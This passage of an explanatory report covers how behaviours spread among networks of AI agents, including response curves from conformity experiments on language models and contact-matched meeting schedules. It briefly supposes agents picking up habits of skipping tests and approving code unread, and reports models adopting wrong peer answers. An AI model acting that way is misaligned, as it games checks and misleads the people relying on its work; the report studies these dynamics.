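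These figures depend on even mixing. *Is higher-order physics different?* (Villegas and Meloni, 2026) describes related work in which the point where a rare habit takes off also depends on how much the triads overlap with the pairs that influence each other. Real populations are also finite, so chance alone can eventually end a habit that is permanent in the equation. Rommens and colleagues warn that two models with the same equation for the share may still differ in how long such a state lasts, which matters most for lock-in.

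### Clustered and random networks

The second prediction is that complex contagion can spread further on a clustered network than on a random one. In a clustered network, an agent's contacts are mostly also in contact with each other, as in small overlapping teams, so several adopters are likely to reach the same agent. In a random network, links join agents regardless of their other contacts. Simple contagion usually gains nothing from clustering, because many exposures go to agents that have already adopted.

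Suppose 1,000 agents form a ring, each linked to the two nearest agents on either side, and an agent adopts a behaviour once two of its contacts have. If two neighbouring agents start, the next agent along has two adopting contacts and adopts, followed by the one after it. The behaviour moves one place per step in each direction and covers the ring in about 500 steps. If one short link on each side is replaced with a link to a distant agent, the next agent in line may have only one adopting contact, and so may the distant agents, in which case the spread stops.

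The spread stops only if agents never break the rule. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) let agents occasionally adopt after seeing only one adopting contact. They compared the ring with a network that keeps each agent's links to its immediate neighbours and replaces the rest with random ones. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the behaviour spread faster on the partly random network when the probability of such an exception was above 0.0074. In larger populations, even rarer exceptions are enough.

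The exceptions carry the behaviour past the gaps in the ring. Once a long enough stretch of agents has adopted, two of its random links are likely to reach the same distant agent. That agent then has the two adopting contacts it needs and can start a new stretch. Eckles and colleagues also found that adding random links to an intact ring speeds up the spread even when agents never make exceptions. Long links therefore hinder the spread only when they replace the short ones that provide reinforcement. A language model that samples its answers will probably break a strict threshold more than once in 135 opportunities, so testers shouldn't expect clustered networks to have an advantage by default.

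*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) maps out when the advantage holds. In its model, each exposure persuades an agent with probability *p*₁ until the agent has met a set number of different adopters, and with probability *p*₂ from then on. If the two probabilities are equal, the contagion is simple. If *p*₁ is 20%, *p*₂ is 80%, and reinforcement begins with the second adopter, two adopters persuade an agent with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 84%, compared with 36% if each had an independent 20% chance.

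The network then determines whether a behaviour reaches many agents or reinforces a few. With six contacts per agent and three initial adopters, a random network exposes 14 other agents in the first step, each to one adopter. A clustered network exposes only six, but several of them see more than one adopter. Wan and colleagues found that clustering won under these conditions:

- Agents almost never adopt below the threshold and almost always adopt above it.
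- Adopters influence others only for a short time.
- Each agent has few contacts.
- Reinforcement begins after a small number of adopters.

Even in the most favourable setting tested, clustered networks won by a 5% margin in only 22% of the parameter space. For AI agents, the second condition may often fail. A message in a shared file stays visible long after it is written, which gives the behaviour time to spread on either network.

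How a behaviour spreads can also depend on its content. In the model of *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks* (2023), a new belief that makes an agent's belief system more stable spreads faster on a random network, while a new set of beliefs that has to displace a stable set spreads faster on a clustered network. So the same agents might spread one norm as a simple contagion and another as a complex one, and a tester would have to check each norm separately.

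### What the signs can rule out

Bistability does rule out one kind of pairwise model. Suppose agents are identical, mix evenly, have no memory and are either adopters or non-adopters, and each agent's switching rate is a sum of separate contributions from the other agents. Both switching rates are then linear in *r*. Multiplying them by the shares of non-adopters and adopters gives a quadratic expression for d*r*/d*t*, so the population has at most two steady states. It cannot be bistable, because two stable states need an unstable one between them.

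Finding a critical mass therefore rules out this narrow class, but several other explanations remain, some of which involve no meetings of three or more. The simplest is a threshold. Suppose each agent looks at three of its contacts and shows the habit at the next step only if at least two of them do. Under even mixing, a share *r* becomes 3*r*² − 2*r*³. A starting share of 40% falls to 35% at the next step and eventually to zero, while a starting share of 60% rises to 65% and eventually to 100%. The critical mass is 50%, even though the contacts never have to meet each other.

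Granovetter's model of a rioting crowd also had no recorded groups. In 2002 Duncan Watts gave each person on an ordinary graph a threshold, the fraction of their contacts who must act before they do, and found that a small disturbance could occasionally set off a cascade through the whole network. Rommens and colleagues describe both models as built from links between two agents, but with a mechanism in which each agent responds to the combined behavior of several others.

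Joint influence on an ordinary graph can reproduce the triad equation exactly. Suppose each agent has 20 contacts and no triads, and every pair of adopting contacts adds a small extra chance of adoption, even if those two have never met. Twenty contacts form 190 pairs, so an extra chance of about 0.066% per pair gives *b* = 2.5. The critical mass is again 15% and the final share 53%. As Pérez-Reche points out, one cannot tell from an equation for the share of adopters whether its *r*² term came from meetings or from agents combining what separate contacts tell them.

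Memory offers a third route. Suppose a first contact with an adopter makes an agent waver briefly, and a second contact during that time converts it. The share of wavering agents is roughly proportional to *r*(1 − *r*), and they meet adopters at a rate proportional to *r*, so conversions are proportional to *r*²(1 − *r*), just like the triad term, even though every contact involves only two agents. Villegas and Meloni cite models with such a weakened state, as well as models of two contagions that each spread in pairs, where catching one makes it easier to catch the other. Both kinds can produce abrupt transitions. Among AI agents, a habit of skipping tests and a habit of approving code unread might each make the other easier to pick up.

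Pérez-Reche argues that bistability in contagion needs joint influence but not recorded groups. Villegas and Meloni stress that thresholds and memory can produce bistability without any simultaneous group contact, and they call at least some threshold rules pairwise. Their disagreement with Pérez-Reche is mostly about what counts as pairwise, and the wavering agent counts only if its memory is treated as part of its state.

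Villegas and Meloni ask that any comparison give the pairwise model the same memory, unobserved inputs and freedom to fit its parameters as the group model. They know of no case in which the pairwise model did worse, but they say that researchers seldom make the comparison. They cite one study in which a pairwise model whose rates could change over time reproduced contagion on a hypergraph, both while it was spreading and after it had settled. A group model's good fit to a single adoption curve is therefore weak evidence of group influence.

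Slow growth followed by a sudden take-off is even weaker evidence of group influence, because simple contagion grows this way whenever *a* is above 1. In *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions*, Sharma and Singh (2026) report tipping points in the growth of simulated cascades on an ordinary graph. Their agents respond to how well the idea suits them, to their contacts and to the adoption rate in the whole population, which many platforms display. The model adds these influences together, so the other agents each contribute separately.

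The triad model and its imitation on an ordinary graph predict different results for one intervention. If an operator breaks up triads while every pair keeps talking as often as before, *b* falls in the triad model but stays the same in the imitation.

| Prediction of the group model | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Small starts die out and larger ones take over | Agents count or remember adopting contacts that never meet together |
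| Adoption jumps as peer influence slowly rises | Two habits spread in pairs and help each other, or a model update changes all agents at once |
| A norm survives after the influence that established it weakens | Each adopter keeps the norm by itself, for example because it is stored in memory, and the trial ends before the norm fades |
| A reinforced behaviour spreads further on a clustered network | Agents apply a strict threshold to separate contacts, or the clusters contain copies of one model that is prone to the behaviour |
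| A behaviour without reinforcement spreads further on a random network | Agents do need reinforcement but sometimes adopt after one exposure, so this result does not show that influence is pairwise |
| Breaking up triads ends a consensus although each pair talks as often as before | The new meetings also changed the length of the chats or the order of the messages, and agents reacted to that |

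## Measuring how an agent responds to one, two or many others

The models of tipping points assume a rule for how an agent responds to several others who have adopted a behaviour at once. Researchers can rarely measure that rule in people, but they can put a language model in the same situation hundreds of times and count its answers. The result is a *response curve*, the probability that the agent adopts the behaviour as a function of how many others show it.

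### The procedure

A tester fixes the model, its instructions and the claim or behaviour being tested, and varies only *k*, the number of others who show it. At each value of *k*, the tester asks the agent many times, each in a fresh session so that earlier answers cannot carry over, and plots the share of trials in which the agent adopts the claim or behaviour. The tester needs trials with *k* = 0 to tell how much the peers added. Researchers have used versions of this procedure to study how agents follow majorities and respond to accepted cheats.

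The number of repeats limits how small a difference a tester can detect. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) used 200 calls for each combination tested, which gives a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) used 30 repeats per scenario, so its standard error can reach nine percentage points.

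The design comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in 1951 had volunteers judge the length of lines after other people had given an obviously wrong answer. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the volunteers erred 2.8% of the time when one person had given the wrong answer, 12.8% when two had and 33.3% when three had.

### What independent exposures predict

Let *q* be the probability that an agent adopts without any exposure, and *p* the probability that one exposure persuades an agent that would otherwise decline. If exposures act independently, the agent declines only if it does not adopt unprompted and every one of the *k* exposures fails. The response curve is then

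*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *q* = 2% and *p* = 20%, the first peer adds about 20 percentage points, the second 16 and the third 13. The peers influence the agent independently, like the two independent objections to the code, so a curved response does not by itself show a group effect.

The rates with zero and one peer determine *q* and *p*, so the formula predicts the rates with two or more peers without further fitting. If we assume Asch's volunteers never erred alone, the formula predicts error rates of 5.5% against two opponents and 8.2% against three. The real rates were far higher, and each added opponent raised them by more than the one before, which independent exposures cannot produce.

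An upward bend can also come from another additive rule, in which each peer adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of adoption. The table compares the formula above with an agent whose log-odds start at −4 and rise by 1 with each peer.

| Peers who show the behaviour | Independent exposures | Equal steps in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | 50% | 27% |
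| 4 | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 68% | 73% |
| 6 | 74% | 88% |
| 10 | 89% | Over 99% |

The last column follows an S-shaped, or sigmoid, curve, which many researchers treat as the mark of complex contagion. It shows reinforcement on the probability scale but not on the log-odds scale, so a tester who declared the log-odds scale in advance cannot count it as a group effect. The curve still matters for the population because the spread of a behaviour depends on the actual probabilities, and an S-shaped curve can create a critical mass whichever scale the tester chose.

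### Three curves from current models

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) ran the procedure on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2026. Each model chose a word to fill the blank in a sentence, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked a word the model chose less often. Each condition had 100 trials, enough to compare individual curves with the independent-exposure formula.

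| Model and the word its peers chose | Alone | 1 peer | 2 peers | 5 peers | 10 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, "apprehension" over "dread" | 5% | 26% | 49% | 74% | 78% |
| Prediction from independent exposures | 5% | 26% | 42% | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Sol, "spectacular" over "breathtaking" | 0% | 9% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Prediction from independent exposures | 0% | 9% | 17% | 38% | 61% |
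| GPT-6 Sol, "indiscriminate" over "wanton" | 0% | 5% | 64% | 49% | 29% |
| Prediction from independent exposures | 0% | 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |

With up to five peers, Claude chooses "apprehension" about as often as it would if each exposure acted independently. The curve for "spectacular" is very different from what independent exposures would give. Even if the true rate with one peer were 17%, and the measured 9% were low by chance, independent exposures would give a rate of only 31% with two peers.

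Equal steps in log-odds could just about explain the jump to 99%, but only if GPT-6 Sol chose "spectacular" about once in 10,000 trials with no peers present. It never did so in a hundred such trials, but that is too few to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 200. Testing additivity in log-odds therefore requires either a claim that the agent sometimes accepts on its own, or a great many trials without peers.

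The third curve is the hardest to explain with separate influences. If every peer pushes the agent toward adoption by the same amount, adding peers cannot lower the adoption rate, whether the amounts add on the scale of probabilities, their logarithms or log-odds. But the rate fell from 64% with two peers to 29% with ten, a drop of about five standard errors. The agent's response to a peer must have depended on how many others agreed, although the experiment does not show why.

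None of this is visible in the averages. For words that the models sometimes produced unprompted, the mean shift towards the peers' choice grew from 22 percentage points with one peer to 49 with ten, but hardly changed beyond five. For words with a very different meaning, the mean shift stayed near zero however many peers agreed.

### From one agent's curve to a network

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) is the most complete attempt to connect response curves to populations. Its agents judged claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. A model cannot have learned the answer in training, and a tester can make the claims less plausible one degree at a time. The prompt stated how many of the agent's ten peers had accepted the claim, added that the rest had not weighed in, and asked for one word, ADOPT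 or DECLINE. Banerjee and Moghaddas calculated the probability of adoption from the model's scores for the two words rather than by sampling answers.

The curves were S-shaped. Banerjee and Moghaddas summarise each by its threshold, the number of accepting peers at which adoption reaches 50%, and changed three things to see how it moved:

- **Plausibility.** Less plausible claims needed more peers. For the Mistral model, the threshold was 2.1 peers for 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C.
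- **Source.** With the main model, Qwen, a plausible claim needed three peers if they were professional meteorologists and 9.4 if they were known for spreading rumours.
- **Persona.** Agents with a credulous persona adopted after a single peer. Those with a sceptical or hardened persona never adopted, even when all ten peers had.

Prior beliefs also moved the threshold. An agent that had read about a heat wave or a cold snap needed more peers before it accepted 22°C. Across 27 combinations of claim, source and persona, the sum of separate effects for each of the three explained 92% of the variation in Qwen's thresholds and 80% in Mistral's. Banerjee and Moghaddas interpret this as a single underlying quantity, how well a claim fits what the agent already believes.

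That result is about how the features of a claim combine, not whether the peers' influences add. When the researchers shifted the curves sideways to line up their thresholds, the curves all had roughly the same shape. This would happen if each additional peer changed the log-odds of acceptance by the same amount, but a rule that depends on the peers jointly could also produce it. The standard persona also describes the agent as tending to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, so an agent that follows it will show something like a threshold whether or not the underlying model has one.

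Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 such agents on a network. At each step, the program calculated the share of an undecided agent's contacts who believed the claim and put it in the prompt as a number out of ten. An agent with three believers among six contacts read that five of its ten peers had accepted the claim.

To test the effect of clustering, they gave agents an average of six contacts, started with 12% believers, and chose a temperature, 36°C, at which the belief might either spread or stall. Over 100 runs on each network, the belief reached an average of 67% of agents on a clustered ring and 43% on a network with random links. The gap was smaller with Mistral (83% against 65%) and with claims about commuting times (62% against 48%). Wan and colleagues expect this advantage when agents almost never adopt a belief without reinforcement and almost always adopt it with reinforcement.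 The agents were copies of one model with one persona, so a cluster of unusually receptive agents cannot explain the difference. Agents never met as a group, so a joint response to separate contacts is enough to produce the difference.

Averaging over many starting points is important in such a test. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (Tschofenig and Guilbeault, 2025) shows that when adoption requires two contacts who have already adopted, a behaviour can often spread from one community to another but not back. A tester who always starts with the same few agents may therefore mistake an effect of those agents' position for a property of the whole network.

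The last experiment looked for hysteresis. Believers could now abandon the claim. The researchers measured the probability of this with a second prompt, which told an agent that it currently believed the claim and how many of its peers still did. Some agents were permanent believers, and the researchers raised their share in steps from zero to 40% and then lowered it back to zero. An implausible claim spread only when there were many permanent believers, but once it had spread, everyone continued to believe it even after the last permanent believer had gone. The area between the rising and falling paths was 0.067 for 22°C, 0.096 for 35°C and 0.252 for 45°C, so it was larger for claims that were harder to establish.

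This resembles the lock-in that the triad model predicts, but it could also arise if each agent keeps the belief stated in its prompt regardless of its peers. To distinguish these explanations, a tester can tell a believer that all ten peers have dropped the claim. If the agent still holds the belief, the consensus does not depend on peers. If it gives up the belief when told this but keeps it when its peers still believe, the agents are sustaining each other's belief.

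The experiments used two small, older models, Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters and Mistral with seven billion. The agents read a stated tally instead of having a conversation, so none of them offered a reason, raised a doubt or noticed that two peers had copied the same source. Networks of 30 agents are small enough for a few early decisions to settle the outcome, and the researchers ran the hysteresis simulations for only 20 steps. The results show that a measured S-shaped curve can produce clustering effects and persistence in a simulation, but they don't establish how large these effects are among today's deployed agents.

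### Two out of ten is not twenty out of a hundred

Banerjee and Moghaddas express every neighbourhood as a number out of ten, so they assume that an agent responds only to the share of its contacts who believe. Baumann and Starnini tested this assumption by asking a small Mistral model whether it would reshare a political post, varying both the number of accounts it followed and how many of them supported the post. When 2 of 10 accounts supported the post, the model reshared it with a probability of at most 1%. When 20 of 100 did, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

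The number of supporters an agent needed before it was more likely than not to share also rose with its number of contacts. An agent with 20 contacts needed about six or seven supporters (28% to 34% of its contacts), while one with 152 needed about 12 to 18 (8% to 12%). This need not be a group effect, because silent contacts may also influence the agent. If each supporter adds to the log-odds of sharing and each silent contact subtracts a little, then ten times as many of both will change the log-odds by ten times as much.

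The difference matters when a tester uses the curve to make predictions. Baumann and Starnini simulated networks of 1,000 agents and compared the results with two forecasts. The first used a separate curve for each number of contacts and closely matched how far posts spread and how many initial sharers a large cascade needed. The second averaged the curves into one. It usually overestimated how easily posts would take off, but it missed a large cascade on a sparse network, where a post about gun rights spread from 1.6% of agents to about 73%. An agent that followed three accounts shared this post with probability 82% after one of those accounts had shared it, while the averaged curve gave 45%.

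Their forecasts also had to allow for repeated decisions. An agent in a network may reconsider each time another contact shares, so by the time *m* contacts have shared, it has had *m* chances to say yes. If *f*(*j*) is the probability that it shares when asked with *j* sharing contacts, the probability that it has shared by then is

*F*(*m*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1))(1 − *f*(2)) … (1 − *f*(*m*))

Suppose the measured probability of sharing is 20% with one contact and 36% with two, as independent exposures predict. An agent that decides once, after seeing both contacts, shares with probability 36%, but an agent that decides after the first and again after the second shares with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.64, or about 49%. To predict a cascade from these measurements, the tester therefore has to know how often deployed agents reconsider. The 49% figure also assumes that refusing the first time doesn't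 affect the second decision, which may not be true of an agent with memory.

Baumann and Starnini needed about two million queries per post to measure a full set of curves for up to 155 contacts. They studied one model and one prompt, so the numbers may not apply to other agents, but the same share of contacts can clearly affect an agent differently in small and large groups.

### How mixed groups can imitate a threshold

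In the experiments described so far, the experimenter chose how many peers the agent saw. In records of real behaviour, the number of adopters depends on how readily the behaviour spreads. In *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions*, Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2026) explain how this can make a threshold appear where none exists.

Suppose a company runs many teams of agents, and each agent picks up a bad habit at a rate proportional to the number of teammates who have adopted it. In low-rate teams, whose instructions encourage checking, each adopter adds 0.1 to that rate. In high-rate teams, whose instructions encourage trust, each adds 1. The habit rarely spreads far in low-rate teams, so they make up 90% of the teams with one adopter but only 10% of the teams with five.

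| Adopters in the team | Rate in low-rate teams | Rate in high-rate teams | Share of high-rate teams | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 90% | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.55 |

Each adopter has a separate and constant influence, so when exposure rises fivefold, the rate within every team also rises fivefold. The average rate, however, rises about 24-fold. An analyst who doesn't know about the two kinds of team would infer from this that adopters strongly reinforce one another.

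Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues derive the same result for teams with a continuous range of rates. In one case, groups of 20 had rates per adopter between 0.01 and 10, with low rates far more common. The pooled curve was nearly flat for small numbers of adopters, then rose abruptly, and then increased steadily. In another case, each extra adopter in every group added less than the one before, but the pooled curve still showed a threshold at around nine adopters. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups.

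These are mathematical examples, and nobody has yet shown that a threshold in real data arose this way. But the conditions are easy to meet in a population of AI agents, where teams differ in their models, instructions and tasks. The false threshold could also mislead forecasts. *Nonlinear bias toward complex contagion in uncertain transmission settings* (2023), an earlier analysis of the same problem, found that such a pooled curve describes the spread only within a limited period.

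### Guarding against a false threshold

Randomising exposure avoids this problem. If the company randomly chose which teams saw one adopter and which saw five, and half of all teams were high-rate, the average rate would be 0.55 with one adopter and 2.75 with five, which is five times as high. Randomisation also helps when measuring adoption probabilities. If exposures act independently, no individual agent's curve bends upwards, so the average curve across agents cannot bend upwards either.

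Even with randomisation, an average curve may not represent individual agents. Suppose half of the agents ignore their peers, and each exposure has a 40% chance of persuading an agent in the other half. One peer then converts 20% of all agents and two convert 32%. A tester who fits the formula to the average would expect two peers to convert 36%, and might wrongly conclude that the second peer weakens the first. If agents have sharp but different thresholds, averaging can also produce a gentle slope. The tester should therefore fit a curve for each agent and each claim before combining them.

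Experiments also need to vary the agent's starting answer, because it can affect how easily peers change the agent's mind. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had previously answered yes or no to a question, and how many of ten peers disagreed. On questions about attitudes, it took 63% disagreement to turn a yes into a no half the time, but 93% to turn a no into a yes. On questions about values, a yes was harder to change than a no.

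An operator who has only records can detect the problem by comparing rates within the same teams. In the example, the teams with five adopters would have had an average rate of 0.91 when they had one, not 0.19, so their rate would have risen exactly fivefold to 4.55. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues suggest that such a gap between the change across groups and the change within them may be a sign of hidden differences.

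Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent contagion complexity*, offer a more formal method for when it is unknown which agents belong together. They simulated two communities, one where each exposure had a 1% chance of success and one where it had a 4% chance. A single curve fitted to all 256 agents was S-shaped. They then fitted models with one, two or more types of agent and tested how well each model predicted agents left out of the fit. The model with two types predicted much better than the model with one, and both types had the curve expected when exposures act independently. When the simulated agents all shared one S-shaped curve, adding a second type did not improve the predictions. The method has so far worked on simulated communities that differ strongly, and it requires a record of who could influence whom.

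A tester should vary who the others are as well as how many there are. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models seven identical wrong answers from peers. The models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no label, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. If the first peers in an experiment come from the agent's own group and the later ones do not, the curve of response against number of peers will flatten for reasons unrelated to number.

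A peer's influence can also depend on which group the other peers belong to, which a count of peers would miss. Soffer and colleagues added a peer from the other group who gave the correct answer. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, adding this ally raised the rate of wrong answers from 16.7% to 21.4%. When the majority also came from the other group, the ally made little difference (7.6% and 8.3%). Most of these effects shrank or disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, so a tester should use the same reasoning setting as the deployed agents.

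The simplest design of this kind takes two particular peers, A and B, and shows the agent neither, A alone, B alone, and both. If the exposures are independent, then

(1 − *P* with both) × (1 − *P* with neither) = (1 − *P* with A) × (1 − *P* with B)

On the log-odds scale, A should instead cause the same change when it joins B as when it appears alone. Testing this takes more trials than measuring a single point on a curve, because the comparison combines the errors of four measurements. If the tester compares A's effect on the probability with and without B, 200 trials per condition leave a standard error of up to seven percentage points. Reducing that to 2.5 points would take about 1,600 trials per condition.

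## Changing the meetings while keeping every pair's contacts the same

Response curves describe how one agent reacts to peers chosen by an experimenter. In a working system, agents encounter their peers in meetings, and comparing small meetings with large ones mixes the effect of meeting size with the effect of having more pairs in contact. If an operator merges two meetings of three agents into one of six, each agent has five partners instead of two, and the number of pairs in contact rises from 6 to 15. Agents may then change their minds more often even if all influence is pairwise, because each agent has more partners to influence it.

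A contact-matched experiment avoids this confound by changing which agents meet in each group while keeping the number of times each pair meets the same. Gu, Cao and Zhu ran such an experiment on small language models in November 2026 (*Same Contacts, Different Rooms*). Larger meetings changed the agents' answers more than reshuffled small ones did, but much of the effect of reshuffling did not require joint influence.

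### Three schedules with the same contacts

The experiment has six members, five of whom form a core. In the base schedule, they hold 40 meetings of three. In 20 of these, each of the ten possible triads within the core meets twice. Any two core members share three of the ten triads, so each core pair meets six times in these 20 meetings. In the other 20, four triads meet five times each, and two of the four include member 6.

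| Schedule | Core meetings | Further meetings | Number of meetings | Contacts between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ten triads, twice each | Four triads, five times each | 40 | 120 |
| Regroup | As in base | Four different triads, five times each | 40 | 120 |
| Resize | Six meetings of all five core members | As in base | 26 | 120 |

Six meetings of the whole core also bring each core pair together six times, so the resize schedule leaves every pair's contacts unchanged. Each change moves 60 of the 120 contacts into different meetings.

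The regroup schedule relies on a small combinatorial fact. Liu and Schaposnik (2026), in *Higher-Order Co-Infection on Hypergraphs*, give two sets of triads with the structure it needs:

- Set A: {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6}, {3, 5, 6}
- Set B: {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {2, 3, 6}, {4, 5, 6}

Both sets contain the same 12 pairs, once each. If agents 1, 2 and 3 have a bad habit, agents 4, 5 and 6 each meet two of them together in set B but never in set A. A habit that an agent picks up only when both others in its triad have it would therefore spread in set B but not in set A.

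### How the models responded

Gu and colleagues used 14 debate motions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. All six members were copies of one model, and each had an initial stance and a human-written argument for it. In each meeting, a member read the others' arguments and chose to support or oppose the motion. The researchers calculated the probability of support from the model's scores for the two options, averaged it over each member's meetings, and then averaged the results across the six members. Every meeting started from the original stances, so no meeting affected a later one.

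Three different cores, ten possible sixth members and all 64 patterns of initial stances give 1,920 configurations per motion. With six models and 14 motions, the total is 161,280, each compared across the three schedules.

A change of schedule can raise support in one configuration and lower it in another, so the changes can cancel out in a plain average. Gu and colleagues therefore used the root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change), which was 4.36 percentage points for larger meetings and 2.59 for regrouped triads. Larger meetings had the bigger effect in all six models and in 81 of the 84 combinations of model and motion. Five other small models showed the same ordering on six further motions.

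Larger meetings also moved support towards the side that most of the core started on, by 1.72 points on average and by 0.61 to 2.85 points in individual models. This fits other researchers' reports that agents in large populations follow the majority. When three or four of the five core members began as supporters, larger meetings raised support in every model. But when only one or two did, support fell in only 8 of the 12 combinations of model and number of supporters. Some models seem to lean towards support in larger meetings whatever the majority thinks.

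Averaged over all configurations, regrouping produced a shift towards the majority of at most 0.03 points in any model. The design almost guarantees a small average. As Liu and Schaposnik note, exchanging agents 3 and 4 turns set A into set B. A similar exchange of two core members converts the base triads into the regrouped ones, and the experiment includes every pattern of stances. Each configuration in which regrouping helps the majority thus has a near mirror image in which it does the opposite, and only differences between the members' arguments prevent exact cancellation. An operator runs only one configuration, however, and regrouping typically moved a single configuration by 1.2 to 4.4 points, depending on the model.

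### Predicting the changes from pairs

To find out how much of this a pairwise model could explain, Gu and colleagues first measured each member's log-odds of support when alone, *a*ᵢ, and the change *v*ᵢⱼ when only member *j*'s argument was present. For a meeting with *n* others, they predicted

log-odds of support = *a*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w* *v*ᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over the others present. They tried four choices for the weight *w*:

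- The sum rule gives every peer its full separate influence, so *w* = 1.
- The mean rule divides the influence by the number of peers, so *w* = 1/*n*.
- The size rule has a separate weight for each meeting size.
- The stance rule also lets the weight depend on how many peers disagree with the member, and on whether the peer in question is one of them.

The weights for the last two rules came from a separate experiment in which one member faced up to six opponents and three allies. Gu and colleagues tested each prediction on a motion they had left out, and they fitted nothing to the group results.

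These rules are pairwise to different degrees. Under the sum rule, each peer's influence is independent of the other peers. Under the mean and size rules, it depends on how many others are present but not on what they think. Under the stance rule, it depends on what the others think, as it does with the changing weights that Llabrés and colleagues need to reduce nonlinear group rules exactly to pairs.

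The researchers also applied a rule at two different points. One method converts the log-odds for each meeting into a probability and then averages the probabilities. The other, a contact network, averages a member's log-odds over all its meetings and then converts the average into a probability. The base and regroup schedules give each member the same number of triads and the same number of meetings with each partner, so its average log-odds are the same in both. A contact network must therefore predict that regrouping has no effect.

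### Why averaging too early gives the wrong answer

Sets A and B show that regrouping can matter even when influences are additive. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 oppose a motion and agent 4 supports it with log-odds of 4. Each opponent who meets with agent 4 lowers its log-odds by 2, and agents on the same side don't affect each other.

| | First meeting | Second meeting | Average probability | Contact network's prediction |
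|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | One opponent: log-odds 2, probability 0.881 | One opponent: log-odds 2, probability 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Set B | Two opponents: log-odds 0, probability 0.500 | No opponents: log-odds 4, probability 0.982 | 0.741 | 0.881 |

Agent 4 meets the same four agents once each in both sets, but its average support is 14 percentage points lower in set B. The contact network doesn't show this drop because it averages the log-odds of 0 and 4 to get 2 before converting to probability. The same change in log-odds moves probability less near certainty, so from log-odds of 2, an increase of 2 adds about 10 points, whereas a decrease of 2 removes 38.

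This example has no group effect on the log-odds scale. A tester still needs to know which opponents agent 4 met in the same meeting to predict its support, so the record must include groups even though the rule is pairwise.

Gu and colleagues prove a limit on the error. For any member, the two ways of averaging can differ by at most

(√3/36) × variance of the member's log-odds across its meetings

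The proof compares the probability curve with its tangent at the average log-odds. Deviations above and below the average cancel along the tangent, so only the curve's bend contributes to the error. The second derivative, which measures the bend, never exceeds √3/18, so by Taylor's theorem the error is at most half of √3/18 times the variance of the log-odds. In set B, agent 4's log-odds are 2 above the average in one meeting and 2 below it in the other. This gives a variance of 4 and a bound of 0.192, while the actual error is 0.140.

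The error can also be much smaller than the bound. Log-odds of −2 and 2 have the same variance, but their probabilities, 0.119 and 0.881, average exactly 0.5, the same as the probability at their mean log-odds of 0.

### How well the rules did

The table gives the typical effect of each schedule change and the share of that effect that the best rule explained. Always predicting no change would give a share of zero. Some rules did worse, so "none" means that no rule did better than zero after rounding.

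| Model | Effect of larger meetings (points) | Share explained | Effect of regrouping (points) | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4.2-3B | 5.61 | 49% | 4.38 | 70% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 3.09 | 34% | 2.30 | 76% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 6.70 | 11% | 3.87 | 30% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 5.33 | 12% | 2.39 | 22% |
| Phi4-mini | 3.22 | None | 1.39 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.23 | None | 1.20 | None |

The 76% for LFM2.5 comes from applying the size rule to each meeting. For LFM2.5 and Granite, most of the regrouping effect could arise as it does for agent 4, from separate influences that happen to fall in different meetings. A tester with only contact counts might have attributed the whole effect to joint influence.

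Whether the rule was applied to each meeting or to the contact network also mattered for larger meetings. With the size rule's weights held fixed, applying it meeting by meeting raised the share explained by 58 percentage points for LFM2.5 and 51 for Granite. For the other four models, it changed the share by no more than two points.

For five of the six models, the sum rule did worse than predicting no change, because it overestimated the influence of larger meetings. The measured weight per peer was between 0.50 and 0.77 with two peers present and between 0.29 and 0.49 with four. Four peers therefore had only 1.16 to 1.28 times as much influence as two. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of opinion, describes a similar pattern in people, in which each additional opinion tends to count for less than the one before.

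The majority's combined weight can grow in larger meetings even though each peer's weight falls. For Granite, two equally persuasive supporters have a combined weight of 2 × 0.662 = 1.32, and four have 4 × 0.403 = 1.61. The size rule predicted 2.26 of the 2.85 points by which larger meetings moved Granite towards the majority, so that shift alone does not show that agents respond to combinations of peers. Averaged over all six models, the rule predicted only 0.65 points of the 1.72-point shift.

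### When a contact network is good enough

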